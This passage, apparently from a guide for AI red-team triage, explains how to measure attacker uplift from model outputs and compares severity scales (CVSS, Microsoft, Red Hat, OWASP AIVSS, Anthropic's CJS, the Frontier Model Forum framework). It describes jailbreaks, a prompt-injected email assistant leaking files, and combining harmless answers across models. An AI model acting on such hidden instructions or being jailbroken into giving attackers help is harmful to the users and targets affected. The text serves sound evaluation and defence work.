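The library's spoiler attacks work almost every time, but they give an attacker very little, because anyone can learn who the murderer is by looking up the plot online or reading the last page. The loan disclosure attack works only about one time in ten, but it gives an attacker more real help because it reveals what a neighbour borrowed last week, which a stranger couldn't find with a search engine.

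Uplift, the attacker's gain over the baseline, puts a number on this difference:

uplift = chance of success with the output − chance of success with the baseline alone

An attacker either has the output or doesn't, so nobody can observe the same person's chance of success both with and without it. Evaluators therefore have to estimate at least one of the two.

Many studies report a ratio instead of a difference. An output that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles it, and so does one that raises it from 20% to 40%, but the second adds 200 times as many successful attacks, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline chance.

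### The attacker, the baseline and the task

In the invented example below, attackers try to break into a company's payroll system within a week. Anyone can download and run the open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it.

| Attacker | Search engine only | With an open-weight model | With a jailbroken model | With the same model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 15% | 16% | 20% |
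| Expert | 40% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

The jailbreak gives the novice 15 percentage points of uplift over a search engine but only one point over the open-weight model. The expert gains 35 points over the search engine and 25 over the open-weight model, so a developer that tested only novices against the open-weight model would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak was nearly harmless. The last column shows that the jailbreak gives users access to most of what the model can do.

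The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes lowering barriers for people without expertise from increasing the maximum harm sophisticated actors could cause. An output can do one without the other. For example, an explanation of a routine laboratory technique could help a student but not a professor, while a small improvement to an advanced design could help only the professor.

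Evaluators also have some freedom in choosing the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that it can be hypothetical, such as a more restricted release of the same model. NTI (2026), a security nonprofit with a working group on biological evaluations, treats the baseline as part of the test procedure, along with the tasks and the scoring. Two evaluators who test the same model against different baselines can reach different conclusions that are both correct.

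How much an output helps an attacker depends on which task it helps with, because most serious attacks have several steps. If four steps each have an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker completes all four about 6% of the time. A model that makes one of these steps certain to succeed raises this to 12.5%. But if another step has only a 1% chance of success, the attacker will fail at least 99% of the time, however much the model helps with the other steps.

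### Reading answers against a rubric

Having an expert read and score the output is the cheapest way to judge uplift. Published rubrics for biology differ in what they score.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, score requests. Experts wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three sets:

| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow range of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted safety researchers |
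| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology: harmless topics, including some close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

The sets are useful for deciding who should see a transcript, but they don't measure uplift, because the graders check only whether the model supplied the substance of what the user asked for. A partial or slightly wrong answer counts the same as a perfect one. Marshall and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound on access to information.

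The rubric in *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) scores replies on four levels, from a refusal at Level 0 to scaffolding for a whole workflow at Level 3. A higher level means a more operational reply, but the scale has no baseline, so a reply that merely reorganised a textbook could score highly.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) has experts score complete attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The experts rate the accuracy and completeness of each step on 11-point scales, then estimate the chance that each step, and the plan as a whole, would succeed. This method takes much more expert time, but it can reveal when a plan has several excellent steps and one impossible one.

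Expert review is a good first check because an expert can reject fluent nonsense. It is harder for an expert to judge what the attacker could have done without the output. Someone who has worked in a field for 20 years may think a fact is easy to find because they know where to look, or that a technique is easy because they have done it a hundred times.

Automated graders could reduce the cost. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports preliminary signs that one such grader matches human experts when both use the same rubric, but calls for a more rigorous study before anyone relies on it. A grader that matched the experts perfectly would still reproduce any weakness in the rubric.

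### Comparing with the model without safeguards

An evaluator can also compare a jailbroken reply with what the same model writes without safeguards. Anthropic used this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests wrote many answers to each test question, and the researchers listed the technical points that recurred. A grader then counted a jailbroken reply as sufficient if the number of those points it covered reached a set threshold.

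If the list has 20 points and the threshold is ten, a reply that covers 12 points will pass even if it puts two of them in an order that could never work. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that rubrics of this kind caught planted mistakes only 10.5% of the time.

The comparison measures how much of the model's ability the jailbreak makes available. It can detect jailbreaks that get past the safeguards but make the answers worse. It can't show whether the ability was worth protecting, because a jailbreak could recover everything the model knows about a topic and still give the attacker only public facts.

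The version without safeguards also sets a rough ceiling on how much a jailbreak can help. If it gives attackers no uplift over a search engine, a jailbreak of the same model probably won't either. SecureBio, which assesses models before release, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that all developers report how their models perform once someone has bypassed the safeguards.

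### Automated task tests

Automated tests work best when a computer can check the result. In cybersecurity, a tester can run an exploit in an isolated copy of the target, then give the same task to a scanner and several rival models. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A tester can also easily repeat the test whenever a new tool comes out.

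Biology has no such shortcut, so most automated tests there consist of questions. A model's score on them can be a poor measure of how much it helps a person. On one molecular biology test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), AI models working alone scored 0.492, while experts without AI scored 0.325. Novices using AI models scored 0.253, so it would have been wrong to infer from the models' score that novices with AI could outperform experts on this test.

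### Trials on a screen and on paper

A controlled trial is the strongest method because it measures how well people do with the model and with only the baseline. Researchers randomly assign people to the two groups, then compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, although only some of the assignments were random. Overall, access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The published figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of the accuracies. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

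One task shows how much the baseline matters. Both groups received the key scientific paper in advance, and the novices without AI scored 0.582, while those with AI scored 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need for a literature search, which AI would have helped with. The result is uncertain, partly because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section.

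Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied how people with limited training plan attacks. In biology, limited training meant at least one relevant college course but no completed degree. One group planned an attack with a model's help from the start, and another used only internet search. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second.

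Some of the plans made with the model's help were rated equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios. An expert who read only the best plans might have reported uplift in the other areas too.

The revision test is less convincing than the comparison of plans made from scratch. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so any improvement could partly come from an extra day's work.

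### A trial in the laboratory

Planning an experiment is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the tasks used a virus that does not cause disease.

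The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues chose the main result in advance, which was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The group with AI did slightly worse, so this result does not show uplift, but it doesn't rule uplift out either. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Its completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

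The trial proved too small because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer process would overstate the effect, since the same analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

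Other results also suggest modest help. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 recorded stages, and on average they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. However, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial can't settle the question for later models, which may make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5 was available only for the trial's last two weeks, and no newer model was included. People may also have become better at using AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, so a real attacker could face obstacles that the trial left out.

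Zhang and colleagues used models from roughly the same period and found much larger uplift. The difference probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen, but has to learn to keep cells alive through practice.

### When the baseline moves

The uplift formula quantifies Anthropic's Log4Shell example, in which the same output is severe in December 2021 but gives an attacker no help today. Suppose the jailbroken model finds the vulnerability in 90% of attempts. In 2021, the attacker's chance of finding it without the model is close to zero, so the uplift is about 90 percentage points.

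If today's scanners succeed every time, the formula gives 90% − 100%, or −10 percentage points, so the attacker would do better without the model. A company that never installed the fix is still in danger, but the model doesn't add to that danger.

The jailbreak could still help an attacker even though this output does not. The model may recognise Log4Shell from its training data, so finding it is poor evidence of whether the model can find new vulnerabilities. Before closing the case, the team should try the same jailbreak on unpublished flaws.

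The baseline can also become weaker. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in spring 2026 and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous questions in the first test and 73.5% in the second, while GPT-5.5 went from refusing 67.2% to 52.3%. A team that had used either model as its baseline could have reached a different verdict a few weeks later.

### The excuse that another model is worse

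A baseline that moves as other models are released gives developers an obvious excuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse for ordinary users. Any other developer could cite those answers to argue that its own model's answers added nothing. Two developers could each make this argument by citing the other's model, because each model is part of the other's baseline.

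Small increases can also add up. If each of five successive models gives attackers 20% more help than the one before, every developer can call its own contribution minor, but the fifth model gives about 2.5 times as much help as the model that preceded the first.

To help assess the risk of releasing the Beam model, its developer tested whether it gave novices more help than the open-weight model Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, since both could be more helpful than a search engine. Poor plans from both groups would be some evidence for that conclusion, but a trial too small to rank the models is also weak evidence that neither gives material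 uplift.

The best argument for the moving baseline is that it often reflects the attacker's actual options. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Blocking those answers would inconvenience legitimate users, while an attacker could switch models.

But a developer should have to show that the other model is as useful. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 379 answers, but that count doesn't show whether the answers would work. Marshall and colleagues note that open-weight models are still less capable than the leading closed models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines, so developers who use this excuse will often have no comparison to support it.

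Another response is to keep a second baseline that competitors' releases don't change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, then how much they add. This would show the gradual increase across five releases, but a baseline without AI is becoming less realistic. Both Hong and Zhang had to keep AI summaries out of their control groups' search results, which an ordinary attacker would have no reason to do.

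Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of requests that every leading model refuses. One developer acting alone changes little, but if all of them refuse, an attacker gains nothing by trying another model. This answers the objection well for models that developers control, but they can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A shared standard can also leave the same gaps in every model. On one dangerous theme, most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered every question.

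A triage team can reasonably use both baselines. The best freely available model is the right comparison for deciding how urgently to block one jailbreak, since blocking it won't stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. Comparing with what attackers can do without AI is better for tracking whether models as a whole are making attacks easier. Developers should expect people to ask for both results if they report only the more flattering one.

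### Wrong answers and missing steps

As with attacks that rarely work, wrong answers give less protection when the attacker can test them, which may take expertise. Suppose a model lists ten possible vulnerabilities and only one is real. An expert who can test each in an hour finds the real one within a day or so. A novice who can't run the tests has a one-in-ten chance of picking it. Anthropic similarly says in its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that unreliable output adds less to an attacker's capability when the attacker has to supply the expert judgment that the output should have replaced.

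A convincing mistake can make uplift negative. An attacker who spends a month on a procedure that can't work might have done better with a textbook. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter attackers more than refusals do, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. That is a reason not to count every confident answer as a success for the attacker. Giving misleading answers on purpose would be a risky safeguard, though, because legitimate users would receive them too.

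When an answer leaves out steps, a reviewer should try to fill each gap using only the baseline before marking the answer as incomplete. If the attacker could find the missing part in a minute with a search engine, the answer is complete for practical purposes. It may help very little if the missing part is the hardest step.

### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker can also combine answers that are individually harmless. Suppose the library's chatbot will not name borrowers, but will say in three separate replies that the only copy of a book about divorce is on loan, that it went out on Tuesday at 10:15, and that it went out from the village branch. A neighbour who saw one person at the desk that morning now knows who has the book. A reviewer who reads each reply separately would pass all three.

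An output can give an attacker real help even if every piece of it was already public. Gupta and colleagues include in a model's contribution the time, skill and judgment needed to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. The fair comparison is with what an attacker could produce without the model, using the same public sources and the same amount of time.

The pieces can come from several models. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could combine models in a "mosaic" to pool their abilities or get around individual safeguards. Marshall and colleagues measured a simpler version, in which an attacker takes each question to whichever model will answer it. Adding five more models to DeepSeek-V3.1 raised the number of answered questions only from 379 to 388, because that one permissive model already answered nearly everything. The study didn't measure how much more dangerous the answers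 become when combined.

To catch such cases, a team can group transcripts by the attacker's goal, including those that graders marked as harmless, and have an expert rate each group as a single output. Doing this for every goal would take a lot of expert time, so it makes sense to start with the goals where the last missing piece would do the most damage. At the library, the team would read all the questions about loans together, even if the chatbot never gave anyone a name.

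## Severity scales for flaws in AI products

The library now knows how often the loan disclosure works and what a curious neighbour could learn from it, but not how the flaw compares with others in its software. Software teams usually compare flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a description of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

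### How CVSS builds a score

A CVSS base score combines exploitability and impact. Exploitability covers how the attacker reaches the system, how complicated the attack is, what kind of account the attacker needs and whether a victim has to do something for the attack to work. Impact covers the loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker changes data) and availability (the system stops working). The assessor picks a level for each item, such as None, Low or High.

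The calculation is easiest to follow in version 3.1, because people can do it by hand. FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, gives each level a weight in its *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. For each kind of loss, High counts as 0.56, Low as 0.22 and None as 0. If the flaw affects only one system, then:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

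base score = impact + exploitability

The score rounds up to one decimal place, cannot exceed 10, and is 0 whenever the impact is 0.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the recipient's AI assistant follows it and sends private files to the attacker. The confidentiality loss is High and the other two losses are None, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The attack works over the internet, is simple, and needs no account or click, so the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The total rounds up to 7.5, which is High. If the recipient had to click something, the last weight would fall to 0.62 and the score to 6.5, which is Medium.

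CVSS suits this finding because data left a system that should have protected it, but it doesn't suit the chatbot that gave an anxious teenager an extreme fasting plan. Nobody read or changed any data and nothing stopped working, so the impact and the score are both 0, however ill the teenager becomes. An assessor could stretch the rules and call the reply a Low loss of integrity, but that would give 5.3, the same score as a chatbot tricked into stating the wrong opening hours.

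### Arithmetic on ranks

A long-standing criticism of CVSS is that None, Low and High are only ranks. They order losses without measuring the distance between them, so there is no obvious reason to set Low at 0.22 rather than, say, 0.25. Either number keeps Low between None and High, but the choice can change which of two flaws scores higher. Both flaws below are as easy to exploit as the email attack.

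| Flaw | Score if Low = 0.22 | Score if Low = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| High loss of confidentiality, nothing else | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The best defence of the CVSS weights is that they reproduce expert judgment. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues) tested whether the version 3 equation matches the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS, and found that it matches them closely, though not perfectly. That is decent evidence for ordinary software, which those experts were judging, but much weaker evidence for AI outputs such as fasting plans.

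CVSS 4.0, the current version, replaces the equation with a table of scores based on experts' ranking of groups of flaws. This removes the multiplication, but people still treat the scores as measurements. According to the version 3.1 *User Guide*, merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more, so the difference between 3.9 and 4.0 can decide whether a merchant complies.

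### Microsoft's levels

For AI systems, Microsoft uses no formula. Its classification describes types of vulnerability and assigns each a level: Low, Moderate, Important or Critical.

Inference manipulation vulnerabilities let an attacker change the model's response to a request without changing the model. They include prompt injection and input perturbation (altering a valid input, such as an image, so that the model gets it wrong). Either is rated Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click at least once.

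The other group, inferential information disclosure, covers attacks in which someone works out secrets by querying the model. The severity level depends on how confidential the information is.

| What the attacker works out | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| A training record, or a missing detail of one | Important | Moderate | Low |
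| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data, or a sensitive fact about the whole dataset | Moderate | Low | Low |

The same stolen message, such as a user's medical question, can therefore get two severity levels, though the harm to the user is probably the same. It is Critical if a reviewer files the attack as a prompt injection that needed no click, but Important if the reviewer files it as input extraction.

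Microsoft's classification accounts for ease of exploitation partly through the number of clicks an attack requires. For disclosure attacks, Microsoft also requires that the attacker can be confident enough of the answer, which rules out lucky guesses. Its staff also consider ease of exploitation when they triage a report, but the classification gives no rule for how much this should change the severity level. This leaves room for common sense but makes ratings harder for an outsider to check.

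Microsoft lists 11 categories of harmful content, from hate speech to weapons. It decides whether a report is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. In deciding, it considers how deep the reply goes, how available the information is and how the user interacted with the model. Content about chemical or biological weapons, for example, is in scope only if it includes information that isn't readily available to the public. A chatbot that swears and one that gives out such weapons information can both be in scope, with no severity level to tell them apart. The draft scales for jailbreaks partly fill this gap.

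### Red Hat's ratings

Red Hat, a software company that also supplies AI models, has four levels too. Critical flaws are easy to exploit and let an attacker read, change or delete other users' data, or act on their behalf, without the victim's involvement. Important flaws do the same but need the victim to take part. Moderate covers attacks that make the model unavailable or steal other users' data from it, and Low covers cases where an attacker fine-tunes the model to give wrong or malicious answers.

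The library's loan disclosure shows how hard these definitions can be to apply. The attacker reads another user's data without that user doing anything, which sounds Critical. But the attack works about one time in ten, so a reviewer might not call it easy. Important doesn't fit because it requires the victim's involvement, while the definition of Moderate also includes stealing users' data. Critical seems the best rating because an attacker can ask again, but a second reviewer could defend Moderate.

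Red Hat does not change a severity rating if someone later publishes an exploit. This keeps severity separate from exploit likelihood and makes ratings stable enough to compare over time. However, a customer who sees an unchanged "Moderate" may not realise that attacks have begun. This approach therefore works only if the team tracks exploitation separately and uses it to set priority.

Like Microsoft, Red Hat does not assign a severity rating to harmful content. If a model behaves unexpectedly without affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability, Red Hat calls the behavior a safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

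### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for AI agents. The security company Spektion (2026) describes it as early-stage, at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

The assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 score, then rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and opacity, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The sum of these ratings determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 gets filled:

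addition for the agent = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of features / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + addition) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. CVSS rates this at 2.1, which is Low. The agent's features add up to 6.5, so OWASP adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, for a final score of 7.1, which is High. With no known exploit, the final score would have been 4.7. Publishing a demonstration would therefore raise this flaw from Medium to High under OWASP's system but would not change its rating under Red Hat's.

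OWASP concludes that when most of the score comes from the agent's features, the team should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the technical flaw won't reduce the risk much.

The scores themselves are less convincing, because all ten of OWASP's examples are rated High or Critical, although CVSS rated four of them Medium or Low. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate core risks, so mild ones were unlikely, but a scale that rates everything as urgent is little help in deciding what to do first.

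The mitigation factor can instead make scores too low. Strong safeguards multiply a score by 0.67, so even a flaw that would otherwise score 10 gets 6.7, which is Medium. One of OWASP's worst examples, an agent that infects a company's internal systems, would drop from 9.9 to 6.6. A red team that has bypassed the safeguards should be very reluctant to rate them as strong.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because they are ranks, and tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. But its own formula already does arithmetic on ranks when it adds up ten ranked features and multiplies the result by another score.

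### Success scores that pass for severity

Automated reports can wrongly present a measure of how well an attack worked as a severity rating. The case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Llama Scout model, labelled 232 findings Critical. The published figure of 34.4% is their share of all 674 attacks, but they make up 40.5% of the 573 findings.

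Dreadnode's *Goal Categories* sets out the company's rules for converting a reply's success score, from 0 to 1, into a severity label. At 0.9 or above, the severity depends on the category of the attacker's goal and is Critical for nine of the 15 categories and High for the other six. Scores from 0.7 to 0.89 lower that severity by one level. Below 0.7, the category has no effect, and the label is Medium for scores of at least 0.5, Low for scores of at least 0.3, and Info for scores below 0.3.

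A fully successful attack is therefore always rated High or above, even if the result is trivial. Three invented replies from the library's chatbot would be rated as follows.

| Reply | Category | Success score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its standing instructions, which tell it to be polite | System prompt leak | 1.0 | Critical |
| The ending of a novel | Content policy | 1.0 | High |
| A borrower's surname, but not the first name | Personal information | 0.6 | Medium |

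A librarian would choose nearly the reverse of this order. In a village, the surname may be enough to identify the borrower, while Microsoft doesn't consider a leaked system prompt a vulnerability. The success score measures how much of the request the attacker got, but severity depends on the value of what the attacker requested and who gets hurt.

The case study has real examples of the same problem. A job advertisement in gendered language scored 1.0 and was rated High. Ransomware missing an important part might score 0.6 and be rated Medium, even though a competent programmer could finish it. Some categories also describe the technique instead of the harm, so the same reply is rated Critical if the operator files the attack under multi-turn escalation and High if they file it under "general jailbreak".

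The totals also look inflated. The platform logged 401 of the 674 attacks as jailbreaks and 20 as partial compliance, which together make 62%. The reported attack success rate is 85%, which matches the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks. At least 152 findings must therefore come from attacks that the platform logged as refusals. Exactly 152 findings are rated Low, so these may well be the same ones.

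Reviewers can correct the labels by hand, and the paper warns that automated graders may overestimate severity. But someone who reads only the summary will see hundreds of critical findings. As with *CART*'s grader, reporting success and severity separately would be safer.

### The same flaw in two products

A base score does not reflect where a product is used, so CVSS has environmental metrics that let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0 uses worst-case values for these metrics until someone fills them in.

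Suppose a clinic uses the email assistant with the hidden-instruction flaw to answer patients, and a software company uses it as an internal test tool with made-up messages. In version 3.1, the clinic can mark confidentiality as highly important, which multiplies the confidentiality loss by 1.5, while the company can mark it as unimportant, which halves the loss. The company's tool also works only from the office network and requires a staff account.

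| | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5, High |
| Clinic | 5.39 | 3.89 | 9.3, Critical |
| Internal test tool | 1.80 | 2.07 | 3.9, Low |

Many organisations never make this adjustment. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only base scores, since it could hardly calculate environmental scores for every user. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports researchers' complaint that too many organisations treat the base score as their own risk. Christopher Turner, who advises the NVD programme, calls relying only on base metrics "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*.

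The environmental metrics don't help with harmful advice, because multiplying an impact of 0 by 1.5 still gives 0, but the difference between the two products is just as large. If the assistant recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, a patient at the clinic might take it, while a tester at the software company would file a report. Microsoft makes roughly this distinction by concentrating more on finished services than on experimental or internal ones.

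Labeling a tool internal can also make a team complacent. If the company's testers have copied real patients' messages into the tool, confidentiality matters as much there as at the clinic. If the tool is an early version of a product for hospitals, the Low rating no longer applies once the product launches. The record should therefore state which deployment the rating covers.

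## Severity scales for jailbreaks

The scales for software flaws describe a weakness in one product, but a jailbreak can work on many products. The library's testers got endings by claiming to be proofreaders, and the same trick on a stronger model might produce working malware or nothing. Microsoft and Red Hat don't assign severity levels to harmful content, so neither company's ratings would distinguish between those two results.

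Three organisations have proposed scales for the jailbreak itself. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum give most weight to what an attacker gains from it. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, gives most weight to how widely the technique works. As a result, the same jailbreak can rank near the top of 0DIN's scale and at the bottom of the other two.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

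Anthropic outlined its criteria for rating jailbreaks on 30 June 2026, as US export controls on Fable 5 ended, and published a fuller draft in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for information only, and the other four run from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes.

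| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond the tools that attackers already have | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | A single vulnerability | Many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps the technique secret | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

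Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak can rate high on either measure and low on the other. For example, a prompt that anyone can paste might produce nothing more useful than a free scanner.

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewer adds up the four scores, and the total sets a provisional level.

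The top score for capability gain is 4. This example assumes that the other axes run from 0 to 2, which would fit the three steps for discoverability that *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes: already public, findable with standard red-team effort, or dependent on specialist work and confidential reporting. Three invented jailbreaks would then score as follows.

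| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public prompt that helps a little with many kinds of attack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| A secret, laborious method that finds one critical flaw no other tool can find | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A public prompt that only repeats common tutorials | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

In Anthropic's examples, according to Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets the highest rating, CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets the lowest, CJS-0.

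The middle row's total is lower than the public prompt's, which looks wrong if the critical flaw is in software that millions of companies run. For such cases, Anthropic lets reviewers raise the provisional level but never lower it. Its listed reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a much worse risk.

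Anthropic also allows a higher level when no fix is likely soon. A delay gives attackers longer to use the jailbreak but doesn't make each attack more harmful, so it would fit better in a decision about priority. It is less clear whether a reviewer may raise the level of a finding whose scoring stopped at zero.

The levels are supposed to guide the response. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It gives the example of a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. None of the four axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, so the reviewer would have to raise the level to account for that.

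Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The card links to the draft scale, so "critical" presumably means CJS-4. The statement would still be true if testers had found a dozen jailbreaks at CJS-3.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wants a common way to measure how serious a bypass of a model's cyber safeguards is. The framework is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

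The four components resemble Anthropic's axes, but each runs from 0 to 3 and the Forum separates severity from likelihood.

| Group | Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Severity | Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, without redesign |
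| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the attack | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Heavy spending on model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The final rating, from low to critical, is based on the sum of the scores from both groups. Capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the rating, and the other components can move it only within that range. In CJS, capability gain limits the other axes only when it is zero. The Forum's rule seems a real improvement because it should keep the public prompt that helps a little fairly low and the secret method that finds a critical flaw fairly high, without anyone having to use discretion.

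The two ends of the capability-gain component appear to measure different things. Suppose a jailbreak removes every safeguard from a small model that is no better at hacking than free tools. The jailbroken model is as capable as the model without safeguards, which suggests a 3, but it adds nothing to what attackers already have, which suggests a 0. The Forum presumably intends the 0, since it treats a jailbreak that adds nothing as outside the purpose of the scale. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds something only if the attack is better than one the attacker could buy.

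Capability scope also reaches its maximum quickly. A technique that works on two unrelated kinds of operation scores 3, the same as one that works on ten. This separates one-off tricks from general methods, but it wouldn't help a developer rank the general methods.

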